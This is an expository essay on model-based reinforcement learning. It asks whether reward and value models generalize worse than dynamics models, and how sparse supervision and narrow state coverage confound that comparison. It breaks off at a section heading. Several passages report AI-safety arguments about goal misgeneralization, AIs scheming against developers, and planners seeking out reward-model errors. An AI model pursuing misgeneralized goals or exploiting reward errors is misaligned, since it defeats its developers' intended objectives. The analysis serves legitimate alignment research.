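# Supervision density and state coverage as confounds in comparing dynamics and reward generalization

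## What dynamics, reward and value models are trained on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each step, the agent observes its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the environment, so that it can use those predictions to evaluate actions before taking them. Such an agent typically learns a dynamics model, a reward model and a value function. The dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The reward model predicts the reward. The value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state in the long run.

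In unfamiliar situations, such an agent's reward and value estimates often seem to fail before its dynamics predictions do. Some of this difference, conceivably all of it, could arise because the three models are not trained on comparable data. Some people in AI safety read the difference as support for the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

### Transitions and returns

The unit of experience is the transition. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the tuple $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$: a state, the action the agent took there, the reward, and the next state. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy, $\pi$. What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

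$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of sequences of transitions. A trajectory is a sequence that the agent recorded in the real environment, and a rollout is one that a learned model generated. Researchers also call rollouts "imagined". The rewards in a trajectory come from the environment, while those in a rollout are the reward model's predictions.

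### Three losses

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the model's prediction and a target. For a dynamics model $f$ the simplest loss is the squared error against the state that came next:

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \lVert f(s,a) - s' \rVert^2$$

Every transition supplies such a target, and the target is as rich as the state itself. A reward model $R$ can use the same recipe with a single number as its target:

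$$L_{\text{rew}} = (R(s,a) - r)^2$$

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023), a paper on reward prediction, describes this squared error as the typical choice. In both cases the environment provides the correct answer, and the model learns by ordinary regression.

The value function is different, because no single transition contains the quantity it should predict. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under policy $\pi$. An agent could wait until the end of an episode and add up the rewards (the Monte Carlo method), but most agents build a target out of one transition and the value function's own estimate for the next state:

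$$y = r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad L_{\text{val}} = (V(s) - y)^2$$

The target $y$ is bootstrapped, meaning that it depends on the parameters being trained, although training treats it as a constant. Murphy gives an example with three states in a row, a reward of 1 at the far end and $\gamma = 0.9$. After the first episode, the agent has the correct value of 1 for stepping from the last state towards the reward, but a value of 0 for the same step from the other two states. The middle state's value reaches 0.9 after the second episode, and the first state's value reaches 0.81 only after the third. The first state therefore had an incorrect target of 0 for two episodes, although the recorded data contained no errors.

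### Where DreamerV3 gets its data

DreamerV3 is a convenient concrete agent, since Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran it on more than 150 tasks with one configuration and many later agents build on it. An encoder compresses each image $x_t$ into a discrete code $z_t$. A recurrent network carries a memory $h_t$ forward from the previous memory, code and action. The dynamics predictor then has to predict $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, that is, without the new image. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, which make up the model state, a decoder reconstructs the image, and two small networks ("heads") predict the reward and whether the episode continues. One loss trains all of this:

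$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rep}}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the sum of the errors on image, reward and continuation. $L_{\text{dyn}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution over codes is from the encoder's distribution, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. $L_{\text{dyn}}$ and $L_{\text{rep}}$ switch off below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training does not keep refining what the model already predicts well. For rewards, DreamerV3 replaces the squared error with a classification over exponentially spaced bins, so that the size of a reward does not determine the size of the parameter update.

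The reward head therefore takes as input a state shaped largely by other losses. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested this in a 2024 revision of the same work's 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, by blocking either the reward and value gradients or the image-reconstruction gradients from influencing the representation. Performance across 14 tasks depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. A wrong reward prediction in a new place may therefore originate in the encoder rather than the reward head, which complicates any comparison of components.

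As for the data, the agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on batches of 16 sequences, each 64 steps long. The dynamics predictor and the reward head see exactly the same recorded states and actions. The critic, which is Dreamer's name for the value function, mostly sees something else. Starting from a replayed state, the dynamics model and the actor (the policy network) generate a rollout of 15 steps, and the reward head labels each step with a predicted reward $\hat r$. The critic's target is the λ-return,

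$$R^\lambda_t = \hat r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\right)$$

where $c_t$ marks whether the episode goes on, $v$ is the critic's own estimate, $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. With $\lambda = 0$ and the episode continuing, the formula collapses to the one-step target $\hat r + \gamma V(s')$.

Dreamer's critic now learns from both predicted and real rewards. In the January 2023 version, Hafner and colleagues trained the actor and critic only on predicted sequences, and Lee and colleagues described the agent that way. In the published version, Hafner and colleagues keep the loss on predicted rollouts at weight 1 and add a critic loss, at weight 0.3, on replayed trajectories with the rewards the environment actually gave. They did this to help in environments where rewards are hard to predict. The added loss still takes its estimates of later value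 from the imagined returns, so the reward model's errors can affect it too.

How much damage can such errors do? Take the purely imagined case, and suppose that the dynamics model is perfect, that the critic fits its targets exactly, and that the reward head is off by $\varepsilon(s)$ in state $s$. The critic then converges to a value that is off by

$$\hat V(s_t) - V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \varepsilon(s_{t+k})\right]$$

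With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward head that predicts 0.01 too much everywhere inflates every value by 0.01/0.003, or about 3.3. A reward head that misses a single reward of 1 ten steps ahead lowers the value by 0.97. Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3 did miss sparse rewards. In both cases the value error comes from the reward head and not the critic, so treating the reward and value failures as two pieces of evidence counts the same failure twice.

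### How related agents differ

How reward errors affect the value model depends on the design. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains latent dynamics, reward and value with one joint loss on replayed transitions. The value target contains the recorded reward, so errors in the reward model cannot corrupt it directly. They can still corrupt behaviour, because the agent chooses actions by summing predicted rewards over a short horizon and adding the learned value at the end. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Newt, which extends TD-MPC2 to hundreds of tasks and keeps the joint training.

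By contrast, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained Dreamer 4's dynamics model on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, then fitted a reward head to sparse yes-or-no labels for 20 tasks. They trained the value head last, entirely on rollouts with predicted rewards, so the "predicted rewards only" description is fully accurate for this agent. The data mixtures also differ. In the later phases, half the sequences were ones in which the player accomplished a task, to strengthen the reward signal, but the dynamics loss was applied only to the uniformly drawn half, to avoid optimistic predictions. On the project page, they report that the reward model identifies success accurately even in imagined scenarios, but those scenarios start from contexts in the training dataset, so this is weak evidence of its accuracy in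 unfamiliar ones.

Agents from 2026 mostly vary these ingredients. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) drops image reconstruction but keeps the critic's two data sources from the published DreamerV3. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) draws a quarter of each world-model batch from stretches that contain a success. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) adds a reward loss on states rolled forward by the model, which brings the reward head's training inputs closer to those it will label. In *AcceRL* (2026), a framework for robot policies, the reward for an imagined step is the reward model's score for the new frame minus its score for the old one, so an error on a single frame enters two neighbouring rewards with opposite signs.

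Also, the comparison barely makes sense for some agents. In Murphy's classification, the game-playing agent MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and policies but not observations, so there is no separate right answer against which to score its "dynamics".

### Familiar data, shifted data and the gap

The training distribution is the distribution of situations from which the training data come. A shifted test distribution differs from it in some way the experimenter has chosen, such as new rooms, new objects, or old objects in new combinations. Murphy distinguishes generalizing across environments from generalizing across states within one environment, and a shift can involve either. A shift can also affect the value function even when the rooms stay the same, because the correct values change with the policy.

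Dreamer 4 includes a good example of a shifted test. Hafner and colleagues trained the dynamics model on video from all of Minecraft but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape. They tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, two regions with different blocks, textures and items. On two measures of image similarity, the model reached 76% and 80% of the score of a model trained with every action. It generalized action effects well, but to regions that were already in its training video. When they also left out the Nether videos, the model predicted poorly from Nether frames.

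Write $S_c$ for the score of component $c$ on some test data. Its generalization drop is the fall from familiar test data, which come from the training distribution but which the component did not train on, to shifted test data:

$$\Delta_c = S_c^{\text{familiar}} - S_c^{\text{shifted}}$$

The component gap for the reward model is $\Delta_{\text{rew}} - \Delta_{\text{dyn}}$, and the gap for the value function is defined the same way. Both require scores on a common scale, which takes some work. The gap is raw if the models are trained on the signals as they naturally come, and matched if an experimenter first makes the signals equal. The claim that learned objectives generalize worse than knowledge of the world requires a positive matched gap, but people usually observe a raw gap.

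### Confounds

A confound is a factor that varies along with the thing being studied and also affects the outcome, so a comparison cannot separate their effects. If a school tries a new textbook in one class and also gives that class twice as many lessons, better marks are weak evidence that the book helped. Here, the thing being studied is whether a component learns facts about the world or facts about reward, and the outcome is the generalization drop. The confounds are supervision density, state coverage and target noise.

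Supervision density is the amount of informative target data a component receives per transition. In the Minecraft task that Hafner and colleagues used for DreamerV3, the agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image at every step of an episode that can last 36,000 steps. Apart from small adjustments for health, it can earn at most 12 rewards per episode.

State coverage is how much of the relevant space of states and actions, including their combinations, the training data contain. In an agent like DreamerV3, the dynamics and reward models train on the same recorded states, so coverage is easy to overlook. But if the rewarded transitions all come from a small region of those states, the data contain a lot of information about the dynamics elsewhere and very little about what earns a reward there.

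Target noise is random or systematic error in what a component is trained to predict. A recorded next image comes directly from the camera, while a bootstrapped value target includes the critic's current errors and, in Dreamer, the reward model's errors.

### A delivery robot

In this invented example, a delivery robot works in a building with many rooms. It records 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, or 100,000 transitions. The reward is 1 when the robot completes a delivery and 0 otherwise, and 200 of the transitions have a reward of 1. Of those 200 deliveries, 190 happen in one room, which has a red counter. The robot uses this record to train a dynamics model, a reward model and a value function, which are then tested in other rooms.

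## Choosing which differences a fair comparison should remove

Suppose that in the other rooms the robot can still predict where it will be after driving forward, but can no longer predict which actions complete a delivery. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what we want to conclude from it. In AI safety, the conclusion is usually that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that an AI system's skills will keep working in new situations where its goals no longer match what its developers intended.

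### "Reality hits back"

The best-known argument for this is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 21, he argues that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". The prediction error rises, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure for neural networks, corrects the belief. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that does well on the training cases but diverges from the intended goal on a wider range of cases.

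This argument combines two claims, that goals get less corrective signal than beliefs and that the signal they do get is ambiguous. Yudkowsky thinks there is something like a single answer to what the environment is like, but "unbounded degrees of freedom" in the choice of a goal, which means many goals fit the same data.

The delivery robot shows how sparse supervision and narrow state coverage can be separate problems. If all 200 deliveries had happened at the red counter, "reward for handing over a parcel" and "reward for handing over a parcel at a red counter" would fit the record equally well. Another 10,000 deliveries at the same counter would not distinguish the two rules. In the actual record, 10 deliveries happened elsewhere, which is enough to refute the red-counter rule. But those 10 might have little effect on a network trained on 100,000 transitions, so more data like the actual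 record would help.

Dynamics can be ambiguous too. If the robot had only ever pushed red doors, its dynamics model could equally well have learned that only red doors open. Yudkowsky's argument for an asymmetry therefore also needs his premise in item 22 that a relatively simple core structure explains why intelligence works across many environments, and that alignment has no such core. On this view, a learner that understands part of the world can work out much of the rest, but a learner that has part of the intended goal can't work out much of the rest of that goal.

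Counting the goals that fit the data does not establish that premise, because the count doesn't account for which solutions training tends to find. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a related argument, that AIs will probably scheme against their developers because schemers can have so many different goals. A similar worry applies here, since a vast number of dynamics models also fit the robot's record and fail in the next room, yet training often finds one that works there.

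A learned reward model is also a predictor. When it predicts a reward and none comes, its loss rises, just as a dynamics model's loss rises when it predicts the wrong next state. So wherever the environment delivers rewards, they correct the reward model's errors too. The argument that reality corrects only the dynamics model applies fully only where no reliable reward signal exists, or where the signal differs from what the developers want.

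### Soares, Millidge and the policy comparison

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), describes the asymmetry using an "attractor well". Many training tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training pulls systems towards general competence from many starting points. But the well leaves open what the system optimizes for, and no similarly strong force pulls that towards the developers' goals.

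Soares and Yudkowsky both rely on the example of human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of their genes in later generations. Humans became capable enough to reach the Moon, but they also invented condoms, which shows that the goal did not generalize. This is clearly a raw gap, because people's senses correct their predictions all day, while selection acts through survival and reproduction, a handful of events per lifetime. We therefore can't tell from the human case whether the goal failed to generalize because it was a goal or because the signal was so sparse.

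A commenter on Soares's post also points out that evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas a model-based AI selects a world model, a reward function and a plan separately. The AI can test plans in its world model across as many scenarios as its compute allows, so the commenter expects alignment to generalize better than it did under evolution. The commenter still sees many problems with the reward function, because the intended one is complex and the data about it may contain systematic errors.

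Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope defend the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, Byrnes summarizes their main point as the claim that people find it much easier to say what they want to happen than to make it happen. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If an AI can learn preferences from people at all, it can learn preferences about things nobody can do yet.

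In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this by comparing reward models with policies on a text-summarization task. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every summary, so it can double as a reward model that ranks likelier summaries higher. Swamy and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and these policy-based ones on the same human preferences, from the same starting checkpoint. The ordinary ones were better at predicting held-out preferences and at picking the best of many summaries from a different source than the preference data. As the number of candidates grew, the models' ranking on this unfamiliar material came to match their ranking on familiar material perfectly.

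Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that the reward is simpler than the policy. In their experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They also give the example of a maze, where a reward model only needs examples of people preferring routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall over routes that don't, while a policy needs data that determine which way to turn at every cell.

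This experiment is carefully matched, but it compares rewards with policies, while the component gap compares rewards with dynamics. In text generation the dynamics are trivial and known in advance, since each action just appends a token. An agent's reward model could easily generalize better than its policy and worse than its dynamics model. The result also shows that a model can score higher on unfamiliar data without having a smaller generalization drop, because it may already have scored higher on familiar data.

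Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person, but he doesn't claim that it cared about the good ones. The difference between recognizing good outcomes and caring about them matters less than usual in a model-based agent, because the planner pursues whatever the reward model scores highly. But the planner may also seek out the reward model's mistakes.

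### Is sparsity a confound or part of the cause?

Giving the reward model as much signal as the dynamics model gets would make the comparison fairer. The main objection is that objectives may be sparse by nature. A delivery comes only at the end of a long trip, and a developer has to spend time judging whether an AI did the right thing, while the next camera image is recorded automatically. If signals are sparse because they are objectives, then sparsity is part of why objectives generalize badly, and removing it removes the effect being studied. Similarly, a study of whether smoking shortens lives should not be restricted to smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs.

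Lung damage is a mediator, a step on the path from the cause to the outcome, whereas a confound doesn't arise from the cause. Whether an inequality in the robot's data is a mediator or a confound therefore depends on where it came from. Deliveries are rare largely by nature. The robot's schedule probably just happened to put 190 of the 200 in one room. The engineers chose to use bootstrapped value targets and could use the Monte Carlo method instead. The objection is therefore strong for rarity and much weaker for the other two. Even rarity is partly up to the engineers, who could reward the robot for every metre of progress.

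Still, the objection is right when an engineer is about to send the robot into a new building and wants to know how agents trained in the usual way will fail. The raw gap shows this, and removing sparsity would make the answer worse. Someone who wants to know whether objectives are inherently harder to generalize needs the matched gap.

The remedy also depends on whether the gap disappears after matching. If it does, developers can fix the problem with more reward data, spread better across situations. If it remains, they could supply as much information about rewards as about dynamics and still get an agent whose predictions generalize better than its objective.

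### Total and direct effects

In causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, these two quantities are called the total effect and the direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines the total effect as the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything else is free to respond, and the direct effect as the change that remains when the intermediate variables are held fixed.

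Pearl's example is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots). The pill also prevents pregnancies, and pregnancy promotes thrombosis. The total effect therefore depends on how likely the women taking the pill would be to become pregnant without it, which varies with marital status and other circumstances. The direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship, so researchers can carry it over from one society to another.

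In our case, the cause is whether a component predicts dynamics or reward, the intermediate variable is its training signal, and the outcome is its generalization drop. Write $\Delta(c, z)$ for the drop of component $c$ when it trains on signal $z$, and $z_{\text{dyn}}$ and $z_{\text{rew}}$ for the signals the two components naturally get. Then

$$\text{raw gap} = \Delta(\text{rew}, z_{\text{rew}}) - \Delta(\text{dyn}, z_{\text{dyn}})$$

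$$\text{matched gap at } z = \Delta(\text{rew}, z) - \Delta(\text{dyn}, z)$$

The raw gap corresponds to the total effect, and the matched gap to what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. Like the pill's total effect, the raw gap generalizes poorly to other settings. A raw gap measured on a Minecraft agent with rare rewards is little help in predicting the gap for an agent whose developers label every step.

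The matched gap has its own complication, since it depends on $z$. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) defines a separate controlled direct effect for each value at which the intermediate variable can be fixed. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has a direct effect on this patient if aspirin is fixed at a suitable dose, but none if it is fixed at zero.

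The matched gap can be defined in more than one way. An experimenter can raise the reward model's signal to $z_{\text{dyn}}$ or thin the dynamics model's signal to $z_{\text{rew}}$, and the two procedures may give different answers. They correspond to Pearl's natural direct effects, which hold the intermediate variable at the level it would have had under one of the two conditions. Such effects are hard to measure in medicine because researchers can rarely test the same patient both with and without treatment, but an experimenter can train the same network once under each condition.

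The analogy is limited because an experimenter cannot turn a dynamics target, which is a whole image, into a reward target, which is a single number, and leave everything else the same. Any unmatched differences, such as the complexity of the two functions, will contribute to the gap that remains after matching. To show that this gap has to do with rewards in particular, the experimenter also needs a placebo target, an unrewarded event that is as rare, simple and noisy as the reward.

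### What each position predicts

Few of the people in this debate state their views in terms of component gaps, so the predictions below involve some interpretation.

| Position | Raw gap | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives only suffer from a weaker signal | Positive | About zero |
| Many objectives fit the same data (Yudkowsky, Soares) | Positive | Positive, especially on tests that the reward data leave open |
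| Rewards are easy to learn (extending Millidge and Pope) | Positive if rewards are rare, otherwise small | Zero or negative |

Yudkowsky holds that objectives have both problems, so he should expect matching to shrink the gap but not close it. All three positions allow for a positive raw gap in an agent with rare rewards, so finding one does little to distinguish between them.

The matched gap is the better test, but a value of zero in today's small agents would not change Soares's view much. He expects the divergence once systems work well far outside their training environments, and expects AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before then. He acknowledges that this makes his view inconveniently hard to refute in advance. A positive matched gap in a small agent would be some evidence for the asymmetry, while a zero would mainly count against the stronger claim that the asymmetry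 holds for learned objectives in general. Goal misgeneralization experiments have produced agents that competently pursue the wrong goal in a changed environment, but these experiments alone don't distinguish ambiguity from a lack of signal.

A matched gap also cannot settle whether future developers will keep supplying reward information as AIs enter new situations. Someone who thinks sparsity is the entire problem and someone who thinks nothing is wrong with objectives as such disagree about this, but both predict a matched gap of zero. Byrnes traces much of the wider dispute to this disagreement. He says optimists tend to picture people supervising the AI at nearly every step, while he expects AIs to discover new options by themselves, faster than people can give their opinions on them.

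### One result, two claims

The robot's two models could both be scored by the percentage of predictions they get right, on tests where half the cases are deliveries. In a hypothetical result, both score 95% in familiar rooms, but in other rooms the dynamics model scores 90% and the reward model 55%. The drops are 5 and 40 points, so the raw gap is 35 points. The company that owns the robot would then have good reason not to trust its reward predictions in similar new rooms. But the gap wouldn't show whether objectives are inherently harder to generalize, because almost all of the reward model's training on deliveries came from one red counter.

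Now an experimenter collects deliveries from many rooms, until the reward model has as much to learn from as the dynamics model. The reward model still scores 95 in familiar rooms, and its score in new rooms rises to 88. The matched gap is 2 points. This counts against the claim that objectives are intrinsically harder to generalize, at least in this building. But it doesn't change the robots already at work, which were trained on the old record and still have a gap of 35 points.

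She could also have thinned the dynamics model's data until they were as scarce and as concentrated as the deliveries. Suppose that model's drop then rises from 5 points to 22, while the reward model's is 40, leaving a matched gap of 18 points. Both matched results can be correct. In this building, rewards would be harder to generalize than dynamics when data are scarce, and about equally hard when data are plentiful.

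## Counting the training signal each component receives

An experimenter who wants to give the reward model as much signal as the dynamics model first has to decide how to measure signal. She could count targets, informative events or bits. In the delivery robot's record, both models receive the same number of targets, but the dynamics model receives 500 times as many informative events and about 110 times as many bits.

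### Targets and events

Every transition in the record has a next state and a reward, so both models get 100,000 targets. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the oldest way of learning a model, where this equality is easiest to see. The agent keeps a table with an entry for each state-action pair. Each visit to a pair adds one to $C[s,a,s']$, the number of times action $a$ in state $s$ led to state $s'$, and adds the reward to a running sum. Dividing the counts and the sum by the number of visits to the pair gives the estimated transition probabilities and the average reward.

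This count doesn't reflect the imbalance, because 99,800 of the robot's reward labels are zero. A reward model that always predicted 0 would be right 99.8% of the time but miss every delivery. Counting the numbers in each target instead exaggerates the imbalance. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers and a reward is just one, but most pixels barely change from one image to the next.

So it seems better to count only informative events, which the experimenter should define as rewards that differ from the usual one. Here there are 200. Counting non-zero rewards gives the same number, but Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to every reward removes all the zeros without making the task any easier to learn. If the robot got 1 for an ordinary step and 2 for a delivery,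 the number of non-zero rewards would rise from 200 to 100,000, while the number of unusual rewards would stay at 200.

She should apply the same rule to the dynamics. A step down an empty corridor is about as predictable as a zero reward. If only 5,000 of the transitions involve something less routine, such as a door or a collision, the dynamics model has 25 times as many informative events as the reward model, not 500 times.

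The number of non-zero value targets overstates how many separate outcomes the value function learns from. Suppose each of the 200 deliveries comes at the end of a different episode. With Monte Carlo targets, all 100 steps of those episodes have a positive return, so 20,000 value targets are non-zero. But the returns within an episode all depend on whether it ends in a delivery, so the value function has 1,000 separate outcomes to learn from, one per episode, and 200 of them are successes.

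An event count also gives no weight to zero rewards and equal weight to every delivery. But a zero after a failed attempt to hand over a parcel is much more informative about the reward than a zero in a corridor, and the 190th delivery at the red counter adds little information to the previous 189.

### The rare-events theorem

There is a theoretical reason to count events, which comes from statistics. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studied a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome $y$ from a list of features $x$:

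$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha + x^\top\beta}}{1 + e^{\alpha + x^\top\beta}}$$

The intercept $\alpha$ sets how common the event is overall, and the slopes $\beta$ set how much each feature matters. Let $n$ be the number of observations, $n_1$ the number of events among them, and $\hat\theta$ the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\theta = (\alpha, \beta)$. Wang proved that, for rare events,

$$\sqrt{n_1}\,(\hat\theta - \theta) \longrightarrow \mathcal{N}(0, V)$$

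where the variance $V$ depends on the features and the slopes but not on $n$. The estimator's variance therefore shrinks like $1/n_1$, and its typical error like $1/\sqrt{n_1}$. When events are common, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in most of statistics.

In logistic regression, each observation adds to the precision of the estimate in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the event for that observation. An outcome that was nearly certain in advance therefore adds almost nothing. If $p$ is 0.002 throughout, 100,000 observations contribute $100{,}000 \times 0.002 \times 0.998$, or about 200, which is also the expected number of events.

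Wang's simulations show the same thing. As the data grew from 1,000 observations to a million, the average number of events grew from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell about ninefold, close to the eightfold growth in events and far from the thousandfold growth in data. In another simulation, with 100,000 observations and an event rate of about 0.4%, discarding most of the non-events caused almost no loss of accuracy as long as more than a tenth of them remained. Cutting the non-events down to roughly the number of events clearly reduced accuracy. Copying the events adds no information, and copying them at random can make the estimate slightly worse.

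For the robot, the theorem suggests that the reward model's error scales as $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.071. If every transition is informative about the dynamics, the dynamics model's error scales as $1/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or 0.0032. The ratio is about 22, but it would be 5 if only 5,000 transitions were informative.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The event probability goes to zero as the data grow, but slowly enough that the number of events still goes to infinity.
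- The intercept falls to make this happen, while the slopes stay fixed.
- The observations are independent, the model has the right form, and the data can determine every parameter.

Some of these are less restrictive than they look. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) replaces $x^\top\beta$ with any smooth function $f(x;\beta)$, which can be a neural network, and proves the same $1/\sqrt{n_1}$ rate. In a simulation where the model had the wrong form, the variance fell 21-fold with a thousand times more data and eight times more events. That is a larger drop than the theorem implies, but still much closer to the growth in events than in data.

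Even so, neither result proves anything about the robot's reward model. A deep network usually has far more parameters than the robot has deliveries, and many parameter settings compute the same function, so the data cannot determine all the parameters. Consecutive steps of an episode are not independent. Gradient descent also may not reach the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The robot's reward may not be rare in the sense the theory requires. Wang and colleagues say their theory applies to car crashes, because phoning while driving makes a crash much more likely but most drivers who phone still don't crash. It may not apply to COVID-19 infection, which is rare in the whole population but likely for someone whose housemate has tested positive. The robot's reward is like infection in this respect, since it is nearly certain once the robot releases a parcel at a counter. A network that already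 represents "parcel released at a counter" might learn the reward from a handful of examples, far fewer than the theorem suggests, but one that first has to discover this feature among thousands of others might need more than 200.

The factor of 22 also concerns the error in the parameters. If the model has the right form, accurate parameters give accurate predictions in new rooms too. If it has the wrong form, it can fit the familiar rooms well and still fail elsewhere. The factor is therefore a reasonable first guess at how unequal the training signal is, but it doesn't predict the generalization drop.

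### Bits per transition

Information theory gives partial credit to every label. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so surprising outcomes carry more. The average over outcomes is the entropy, which for a yes-or-no label is

$$H = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.002$, a delivery carries about 9 bits and a zero about 0.003, for an average of 0.021 bits per label. The reward labels in the whole record total about 2,080 bits, 86% of which come from the 200 deliveries. Adding a constant to every reward leaves these numbers unchanged, so measuring in bits avoids the problem that Arumugam and colleagues raise for non-zero rewards.

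Suppose the building is a grid, and the dynamics model has to predict whether the robot will stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. If the five outcomes are equally likely, each target carries $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. The record contains 232,000 bits of dynamics targets, about 110 times the number of bits in the reward targets.

But 2.3 bits is an upper bound on what the model can learn from a target, because much of the record is redundant. Once the dynamics model has learned that driving north from a certain cell leads to the next cell north, it learns nothing from seeing it again. Suppose the building has 500 cells, the robot has five actions, and each action always has the same result in the same cell. A complete description of the dynamics is then a table of 2,500 entries, which takes at most 5,800 bits. The remaining 226,000 bits in the record are repetition.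 Regularities shared across cells would shorten this description further. Randomness also inflates the record's bit count, since a slippery floor makes the next cell harder to predict without giving the model anything more to learn.

The 0.021 bits per reward label is also an upper bound, for the same reason, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller than 110.

An experimenter can get a better estimate by recording the model's log loss on each new target, in bits, before training on it, and subtracting the loss that remains after training. The sum of these differences estimates how much the model learned. It depends on the model, as it should, because an image of a door is more informative to a network that has never been trained on one.

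Even a perfect estimate of the number of bits would not show what those bits are about. Only roughly 90 bits of the reward labels, from the 10 deliveries made away from the red counter, are evidence against the red-counter rule.

For the value function, Arumugam and colleagues propose a measure of how much an agent's actions reveal about its returns. Let $Z$ be the return that follows action $A$ in state $S$. Their measure is

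$$I(A;Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(Z \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z \mid s)\big)\right]$$

which is the average difference, in bits, between the distribution of returns after a particular action and the distribution over all actions the policy might take. They call a task information-sparse if this quantity is close to zero for every policy the agent might start with.

At a junction far from any counter, the untrained robot turns left or right at random. If it completes a delivery in 21% of the episodes in which it turns left and 19% of those in which it turns right, the outcome has an entropy of 0.72 bits, but the turn accounts for only about 0.0005 bits of it. The value function therefore needs many episodes to learn that the cell on the left is slightly better. A reward for getting closer to the counter would help, because nearly every step would then have a visible effect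 on the return.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same measure and distinguishes sparse rewards from delayed ones, which researchers often confuse. If the robot received a reward for every parcel, but 50 steps late, its rewards would be frequent, but it would still be hard to tell which actions had earned them.

### How many bits a learner needs

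Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation for language models in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their model writes $k$ solutions to each maths problem and gets a reward for each correct one. They argue that without the rewards, the solutions contain no information useful for improving the model. Each problem therefore supplies only $k \cdot H(R)$ bits of useful information, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward. This is at most $k$ bits when the reward is binary.

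The robot's 0.021 bits is the same $H(R)$, calculated for a reward that comes once in 500 steps. The language model could already solve 76% of GSM8K, a set of 7,500 maths word problems, so each of its rewards initially carried up to 0.8 bits, almost 40 times as much. Both rewards are binary, so the robot's figure is low because its reward is rare.

Morris and colleagues made three passes through the problems with four solutions per problem, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits of information in total. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91% by adjusting only 13 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, reached 83% with the same 13 parameters, although a written solution contains many more bits than a few rewards. They hypothesize that imitation makes the model learn irrelevant details, whereas rewards single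 out the features that matter.

The bound applies to improving a policy, and the robot's observations are useful to its dynamics model. But the experiment still shows that a learner with less information can improve more. The model in the experiment had presumably already learned most of the necessary maths, so it needed few bits to do better. Supervision density measures only how many bits a component receives, and components can differ in how many they need. A reward head trained on good features could also need few bits, while one trained from scratch could need far more than 200 deliveries supply.

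### Why tabular theory finds rewards easy

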